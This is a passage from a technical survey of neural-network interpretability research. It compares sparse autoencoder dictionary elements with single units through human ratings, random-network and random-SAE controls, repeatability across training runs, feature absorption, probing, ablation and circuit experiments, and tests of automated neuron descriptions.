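The quality of the SAEs doesn't seem to explain the results. SigLIP's SAE reconstructed its activations best, accounting for about 90% of the variation, compared with 72% for the larger supervised model. When the researchers counted only elements that reappeared in a second SAE, no model's localizability score changed by more than about 0.03. But the researchers chose elements by how much each mattered for sorting images into categories, which may have favoured models that had learned that task.

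Elements were easier to understand in models where they tended to be active in small, well-defined areas. The correlations across the six models were 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. This makes sense, since a small area gives people something definite to point at or name.

Colin and colleagues' evidence gives less support to their further claim that a model's readability is unrelated to its performance. The correlations between readability and performance at classifying images or dividing them into regions were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None was significant, but with only six models, the tests could easily miss a real trade-off.

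The study doesn't compare SAE elements with units, so it can't show which are easier to understand. It does show that an SAE doesn't guarantee readable elements, because how readable they are depends heavily on the model.

### A blinded rater for a language model

The best-known human comparison for language models is much smaller. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated units and SAE elements from the one-layer model without being told which were which. Bricken and colleagues report 412 ratings across 162 units and elements.

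For each one, Jermyn looked at text that activated it and the tokens it made more likely, formed an interpretation, and gave points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3);
- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (0–5);
- how well the tokens it made more likely fitted it (0–3);
- whether any of those tokens that didn't fit had clearly different effects in size from those that did (0–1);
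- how specific the interpretation was (0–3).

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth item doesn't apply when all the tokens fit. The median unit scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median SAE element scored 12.

The difference is far bigger here than in the image experiments, partly because the test was stricter. Bricken and colleagues, like Gorton, sampled from the whole range of activation, and Jermyn rated each interval separately. Colin and colleagues took a unit's reference images from the 150, out of 50,000, that activated it most, so their test would have missed any mixing at lower activations.

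The scoring also penalises units that respond to several kinds of text, even when each kind is easy to recognise. For example, one unit in the model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a rater looking for a single interpretation might well give it a score of 0. Such a score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a unit is impossible to understand.

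Relying on one rater, Jermyn, who was also an author, is a weakness even though the labels were hidden. Jermyn may sometimes have been able to guess which were the SAE elements, because in random text they were inactive on an average of 88% of tokens, compared with 54% for the units. Still, guessing seems unlikely to explain a gap between 0 and 12.

The result may not apply to larger models. The model tested had only 512 hidden units to represent text ranging from Korean to HTTP requests, so each unit may have responded to an unusually wide mix of inputs. The audit of Qwen3-32B, a far larger model, was much more favourable, but it also used an easier standard. To find out how much of the difference comes from the model, researchers could have blinded raters score units and SAE elements from a large model across the full range of activations, as Jermyn did.

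## Control tests of learned features

People find dictionary elements easier to understand than single units, but the network doesn't necessarily use the elements that look clear. An SAE produces a dictionary from any vectors it is trained on, and its elements may look clear because of the input data or the SAE's own training. Researchers check for this by changing something that should affect the results, such as whether the network is trained, or something that shouldn't, such as the SAE's random starting weights.

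### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same average and spread as the trained ones;
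- the same random model, but with the trained token embeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model, but with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears.

For 100 elements from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge which marked tokens in other passages activated the element. The version with constantly changing embeddings scored close to chance, as expected. But the networks with random weights often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the largest size. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model.

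A likely reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure of the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are their directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE can still learn an element for the token "lion", although the network has learned nothing about lions.

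Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the elements responded to. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of an element's activation that fall on different tokens, the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

is 0 for an element that responds to one token and about 3 for one that responds equally to 20. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the elements became more abstract. In the random networks it stayed low. So SAEs do seem to find something extra in trained networks, but a high average explanation score isn't evidence of it.

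*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field needs controls like this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

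The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT model that has random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it checks whether each principal component in each layer correlates with how positive the sentence is. Some correlations pass the usual 5% threshold, but about ten of 200 such tests would pass on pure noise. Correcting for the number of tests addresses this problem, but not effects that are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network, so the paper also recommends comparing results with random networks. Researchers can also randomise a single block, use a partly trained copy, or rotate the activations, as Bau and colleagues did when they tested single units.

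### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and dictionaries of 73,728 elements. In one version the elements' directions stayed random throughout training. In another the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust an element's threshold but not which pattern it responded to. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

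The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. They accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs, and a language model's explanations of their elements were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. They did just as well on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak in Paris.

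Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful elements. I think the soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because those SAEs could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude.

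The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did much worse on some measures. They accounted for only 58–60% of the variation and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with about 0.73 for the trained SAEs. But at one sparsity setting, the single random direction that best detected a known concept did as well as the best trained one, with an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

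Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They built vectors of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common features.

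The TopK result shows that the features were recoverable, at least in the simpler case, so the other SAEs failed because of how they learn. But the failure rates may not carry over to language models, where interference between features would be weaker if Gemma is typical. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference along any direction is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26.

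### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched the 32,768 elements of one dictionary one-to-one with those of the other to maximise average similarity. They counted an element as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

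The SAEs shared only 42% of their elements. For SAEs with 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's elements appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared elements were hard to explain, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses clear elements that another would find. Single units don't have this problem, since everyone who inspects a given network sees the same units.

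Repeatability also depends on the SAE's settings. Older ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more repeatable than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap between runs. Larger dictionaries reduced it, so making the dictionary bigger doesn't seem to lead towards one true list of features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 elements, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an element of one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the other 95, though most elements reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and perhaps because they used a smaller model and dictionary.

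The unstable elements, which almost never reappeared, also contributed less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing a set of stable elements damaged both much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable elements being active less often. Explanations of unstable elements mentioned word fragments 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

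Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable elements are different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. For example, one SAE might learn four directions at right angles, which we can use as axes. Another might learn

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

These span the same four-dimensional space, but each has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any of the original four, so every element would count as missing. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the space spanned by one SAE's unstable elements closely matched the space spanned by another's. However, that space took up roughly 60% of the layer's effective dimensions, so some agreement is unsurprising.

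They also pooled the elements of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the most repeatable ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the activations almost as well. This reduces the role of luck, but a repeatable element can still be wrong if the training objective produces the same mistake every time.

### Splitting, combining and absorption

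The objective causes feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one element into several. In *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), an SAE for Gemma 2 2B has one element for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for a small "l". Both are easy to understand, so this does little harm. But we can't tell from the SAE whether the network itself has one feature here or two.

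Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some dictionary size gives a complete list of elements that can't be broken down further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 elements on GPT-2, then added elements from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An added element contained something new if it improved the reconstruction, and mostly repeated what was already there if it made the reconstruction worse. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 elements, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size.

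Larger dictionaries also combined elements. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six elements uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have an element for every combination and use only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

To look for elements that combine simpler concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 elements from the first. An element for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with "E". Given only descriptions of an element's parts, a language model picked the right element from five options 73% of the time.

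These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which the network must use to recall facts about him. So the breakdown shows that related elements have overlapping directions, but not that the network assembles "Einstein" from the parts.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "the word short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its vector is (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

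| Active elements | Sum of activations |
|---|---|
| "Starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | 2 |
| One element along (0.71, 0.71), at 1.41 | about 1.41 |

The penalty favours the single element, as in the earlier example of three features in two units. Because "short" always starts with "s", the SAE's element for "short" can point along the diagonal with no loss. The element for "starts with S" then stays off for "short" but fires for most other words that start with "s".

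Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. The element for "short" contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main S element but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the element to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the S direction from it.

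Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. TopK SAEs have it too, because using one element instead of two lets another element be active. Matryoshka SAEs should in principle resist it, since their smallest group of elements has to rebuild the vector without the specialised ones.

Absorption matters most to someone who uses an element as a detector. The top examples for the S element all start with "s", and they don't show that "short" is an exception. The SAE introduces this exception, whereas any strange exceptions in a unit are facts about the network.

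### What the reconstruction leaves out

The activations of all the units in a layer describe it exactly. An SAE leaves an error, and researchers usually measure how much this matters by replacing the real activations with the SAE's output and seeing how much worse the model predicts the next token. The loss recovered is

(L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, Lₛ is its loss with the SAE's output, and L₀ is its loss when all the activations at that point are zero. Leask and colleagues give these figures for GPT-2:

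| Dictionary size | Average active elements | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

A dictionary 128 times as large reduced the error by 58%, but the last doubling reduced it by only about 6%.

A score of 98% can look better than it is because the baseline is a model with its activations set to zero, which barely works. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and the loss with zeros is 10. Recovering 98% of the difference leaves a loss of 3.14, so the probability the model gives to the correct token is typically about 13% lower. Replacing the activations with their average does less damage than setting them to zero, and against that baseline the largest SAE scores 97.0%.

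The error is also spread unevenly. The smallest SAE had no element for "make sure", and its average error was 3.29 where the larger SAE's element for that phrase was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Someone who reads only the active elements could therefore miss a feature without knowing it.

### SAE elements against ordinary probes

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE elements whose activations differed most between the two answers and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with ordinary probes trained directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations.

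They tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's existing methods would improve results if the researcher always picked the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of examples, the researcher would pick the SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when there were few examples or when one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes when the training data contained wrong labels, and often when the test data differed from the training data. One element detected "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

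An unequal comparison could have exaggerated the advantage of probes that read SAE elements. When both SAE probes and ordinary probes used only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when both could.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are the wrong tool for this task. If a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, a probe can learn it directly. An SAE may be more useful for discovering features that nobody thought to look for.

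Kantamneni and colleagues' own work includes two examples. An element for ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels proved doubtful, and the majority answer from three language models differed from 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an element for punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

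When the researchers later examined ordinary probes, they found the same problems. That weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't remove it, since they first noticed both problems through SAE elements. Public databases already have explanations for many elements, which makes this kind of search quick. But these are individual successes, and in Anthropic's comparison of SAEs with natural language autoencoders, SAEs didn't reliably help AI agents discover why a model behaved oddly, which is the kind of task SAEs should be good at.

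### Elements that are still ambiguous

Some dictionary elements are themselves polysemantic, and averages can hide this. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how much each element contributes to an input's total activation:

ρᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

They call this dominance. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant elements were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. If a dictionary has 990 clear elements that are rarely active and ten mixed ones that are nearly always active, 99% of its elements are clear, but the mixed ones will appear in almost every explanation.

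This matters more for some SAEs than for others. The ten most frequently active elements typically made up 7.8% of an input's total activation, but in some SAEs they made up more than 30%. Sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few elements. A stronger sparsity constraint may therefore suppress minor elements without making the main ones clearer.

Random samples can also miss flaws in explanations of rarely active elements. Zhang and Wang give the example of an element that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have only about a 10% chance of including either, so it would rarely show that an explanation mentioning only Socrates was incomplete.

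No simple measure seems able to replace checking the dictionary's elements. In Chiaburu and colleagues' study of 27 image SAEs, the readability scores did not correlate with standard measures of reconstruction, sparsity or similarity between the dictionary's directions. The standard measures did not agree with one another either.

### When features lie along a curve

Some of the difficulty may come from expecting every feature to be a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours form curves or curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation vector gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the positions in between seem meaningful too.

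To see what an SAE does with such a shape, imagine a ring with points (cos θ, sin θ). Only the angle θ varies, and two axes are enough to describe the whole ring. Now suppose the SAE can use only one element at a time and spaces m elements evenly around the ring. If a point is at an angle δ from the nearest element, the best reconstruction leaves a squared error of sin²δ. The largest possible δ is 180°/m, so the worst error is:

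| Elements on the ring | Largest squared error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.146 |
| 16 | 0.038 |
| 32 | 0.010 |

Adding elements always reduces the error, so a larger dictionary will cut the ring into smaller pieces, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Each piece may look like a clear, separate feature, although the network has only one continuous variable. In practice, however, they found that many elements overlap, with some responding to narrow parts of the curve and others to broad parts.

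One remedy is to look for groups of elements that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, these groups recovered the original shapes. An SAE can therefore preserve a curve even if no single element reveals it, but researchers have to group the elements to recover it.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves explain why SAEs differ between training runs, because many sets of elements can cover the same shape equally well. A simple ring probably isn't enough to explain the low overlap between runs, and the explanation needs shapes that spread over more dimensions. If we rotate eight elements evenly spaced around a ring by half a gap, each still has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the nearest element of the original set, well above the usual threshold of 0.7.

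### "Representational atoms"

Hu, Cao and colleagues take a more optimistic view of what SAEs can identify. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), they define atoms as directions that can rebuild a network's activations from sparse combinations while remaining distinguishable from one another. They score a set of directions on two criteria. Fidelity is the share of the variation that the directions account for. Stability measures how nearly they satisfy

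μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

where K is the number of directions active at once and μ is the largest overlap between any two. If three are active, the overlaps must be below 0.2, and if 50 are active, below about 0.01. When the condition holds, no other equally sparse combination of the same directions gives the same vector. A stability of 100 means that it holds even for the largest overlaps and the most crowded inputs.

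Hu and colleagues prove that SAEs with activation thresholds can find such atoms under suitable conditions. They then tested a version called BiJumpReLU, whose elements can be active in either the positive or the negative direction. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, the average scores were:

| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google's public SAEs, larger size) | 75.5 | 67.4 |
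| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the best average on both criteria in all eight combinations of model and dataset. More stable atoms also tended to have clearer meanings. This is good evidence that SAE design matters and that some faults of earlier SAEs are avoidable.

Neurons had high fidelity but low stability. However, the "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs reconstruct, not hidden MLP units, and nearly all of these coordinates are usually nonzero at once. If all 2,304 coordinates in Gemma 2 2B count as active, the condition requires overlaps below about 0.0002. Coordinate axes are at right angles, so they would ordinarily pass, but Hu and colleagues' overlap formula depends on the model's activations, so even perpendicular axes can overlap. Coordinates are therefore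 almost bound to score badly, and hidden units that are mostly inactive could do much better.

"Stability" here also differs from stability across random starts. The condition guarantees that a vector has only one sparse description within a given dictionary. It doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would learn the same dictionary, and the scores in the table don't test this. TopK recovered by far the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data but has the lowest stability here, so the choice of criterion matters a lot. Training several BiJumpReLU SAEs from different random starts, and testing them on artificial data with known features, would show whether their atoms reflect the network or only one particular dictionary.

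## Experiments that switch units and features off

Pictures, example texts and human tests show what activates a unit or a dictionary element, but not whether the network's output depends on it. A unit could respond clearly to beds but have no effect on later layers, and a unit whose responses seem to have no clear pattern could be essential. Researchers test this by changing an activation while the network is running and measuring the effect on the output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average.

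### Clear units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones a network relies on. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one category of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 2.0 for that category and 0.1 for the others scores about 0.9, and one that responds equally to all categories scores 0.

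Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. A much larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, also depended no more on its selective units than on the rest. They warned that searching for the input that most excites a single unit "may be misleading" as a way to understand a network.

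A unit can respond to only one thing without being selective for a category, though. Curves appear in photographs of almost everything, so a unit that responded only to curves would have low selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features, and that their results might not apply to it.

Their measure of damage, overall accuracy, also did not show large losses in individual categories. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each category separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 categories, a fall of 23 points in one lowers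 the average by just 0.06 points.

In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused accuracy to drop by over 10 points in at least one category when removed. Some of these large drops must be due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues chose the largest of 365 drops for each unit and had only 200 test images per category. But the categories with the largest drops usually matched the images that activated the unit most. For example, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs. Selectivity did predict how much accuracy fell in a unit's worst-affected category, so the two groups' results are compatible.

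Removing units one at a time can also underestimate their importance. Suppose two units both detect beds, and a later unit fires if either is active. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect beds. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain why studies of selective units had conflicting results, since experiments that removed many units together found selectivity mildly beneficial. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that removing the ten most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

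*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a further problem with ablating units after training: the rest of the network learned to work with those units present. Ablation can show that the finished network depends on a selective unit, but not that the network needed to learn one. To test whether networks need selective units, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on selectivity during training. In a follow-up study, networks with less selective units handled naturally degraded images better.

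The replacement value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because a unit that is usually off and occasionally very active rarely produces its average value, so holding it there sends later layers an unusual signal.

### How to test a circuit

Later researchers looked for the set of units behind one behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer.

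They measured the model's preference as m, the score it gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the same verb in the wrong form. Their procedure was:

1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Estimate how much each unit's change in activation between the two sentences contributes to m.
3. Put the units with the highest estimates into the circuit.
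4. On 40 new pairs, set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measure m again.

Let m(M) be the preference of the whole model, m(C) the preference when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) the preference when every unit is at its average. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. The other measure reverses the experiment. It ablates the circuit and leaves everything else, which we can call R, working normally:

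completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Despite its name, completeness should be low, because if a circuit is complete, the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Using both measures guards against the problem that redundancy caused in the earlier experiments. If two groups of units can each handle agreement alone, a circuit containing only one group will have a faithfulness of 1. But ablating that circuit leaves the other group working, so completeness will also be close to 1, and the researcher will know that the circuit is missing something.

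### Why the place of measurement matters

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from an MLP's hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the same quality made from the coordinates of its output. They attribute this to the hidden activations' privileged basis, which the output coordinates lack.

The gap can arise, in an extreme case, because a single hidden unit carries the information that the subject is plural. When that unit fires, it adds its column of output weights to the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates in this model. If the column spreads the unit's effect evenly, a circuit of output coordinates needs about 3,700 of them to keep 90% of the effect, while a circuit of hidden units needs one unit. Earlier comparisons that used output coordinates as their "neurons" therefore made units look much worse than they had to.

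Even so, circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE elements. The remaining gap came from how the researchers estimated each unit's contribution. Ablating units one at a time would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

score = (v − v′) × (change in m per unit change in v)

where v is the unit's activation on the original sentence and v′ its activation on the altered one. The rate of change depends on where one measures it, because the model isn't linear. A common method, Integrated Gradients, averages the rate over several points between v′ and v, which is slow and can be noisy.

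Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the model as if it were linear around one input. RelP holds fixed the attention weights, part of each unit's nonlinear function, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Gated units still multiply two sums together, and the usual calculation credits each sum with the whole product. If the sums are 3 and 4, each gets 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves each credit to 6, so the total equals the product. It uses these simplifications only to choose the units, and the final test runs on the unchanged model.

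With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE elements. In two Gemma 2 models, hidden activations also did far better than output coordinates and came close to SAE elements even without RelP.

Arora and colleagues allowed an SAE's reconstruction error into the circuit as a single node, even though it can carry everything the SAE missed, so the comparison wasn't biased against SAEs in this respect. But the SAEs decomposed MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. An SAE for the hidden activations might have given an even smaller circuit.

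A small circuit also isn't necessarily easy to understand. Choosing between "is" and "are" requires very little information, and a unit that mixes grammar with something unrelated could still work well in these sentences if the unrelated thing never appears in them. The connections are also less sparse than the units. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important units and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

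### From Dallas to Austin

A question about state capitals is a better test of whether the units in a circuit are readable. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had previously used transcoders to find these steps in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the units of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

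They found 257 units with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the transcoder study.

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Doing this to any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of one unit from the "say a capital" group was enough, in most of the 50 questions they tested, to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

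This is good evidence that single units can carry an identifiable step of a computation. It is weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 units by hand, partly for their clear descriptions, and the other 234 also affected the answer. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### Switching off the weak activations

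Tigges and colleagues looked beyond narrow tasks like agreement and capitals and asked how much of a model's unit activity matters for ordinary text. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 hidden units in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%, as mentioned earlier.

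If the original loss were 2, the increase would be 0.058, and the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%. That is a small effect for removing so much. The experiment also avoids the problem with redundancy, because it removed the weak activations all at once, so they couldn't compensate for one another.

The result affects how to judge a unit that looks mixed. Even the clean curve detectors respond to a variety of things at low activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that units have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, an observer who concentrates on the extremes is looking at the examples the model depends on most, as well as the tidiest ones. The small effects of weak activations could still matter for unusual tasks that barely affect the average loss.

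Each unit's strong firings were grouped into modes according to both the earlier units that drove them and the later components that used their output. Most units had only one important mode. Counting modes is a more direct measure of how many roles a unit plays than checking whether its top examples look alike, since two groups of text can look unrelated and still play the same part in the computation. However, the number of modes depends on how finely the patterns are grouped, as does the number of facets for an image unit.

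### Testing written descriptions

People can't inspect all of the hundreds of thousands of units in a model, so researchers have language models describe them. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of units, then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it alone to predict the unit's activation on each token.

OpenAI's announcement, as reprinted in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), reported that the vast majority of explanations scored badly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanation. They also improved when the researchers trained the model under study with a different activation function, so the explanations were not the only cause of the low scores.

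*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations in two further ways. It checked whether a unit fired for all text about the stated concept and no other text, and whether changing the unit's activation changed how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had many errors, and interventions based on them had little or no effect.

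Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that run experiments on a unit before describing it, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A separate model read a description and judged whether the unit would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated unit's activations repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
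- **Writing.** A model wrote text that made the units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy alternative. A description such as "text about Colorado" rules out nearly all of it. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. False alarms are also a problem for units that rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the unit fires and when it doesn't. The judge will find 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the others, so the unit will fire in only about 16% of the flagged passages.

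The simulation result is more informative because it tests whether the description captures the parts of the unit's activity that affect the model's loss. Suppose ablating a unit raises the loss by 0.010, of which 0.008 is repairable. A score of 73% then means that the simulated activations remove about 0.006 of the increase. A description can miss many weak activations and still score well if it gets the influential ones right.

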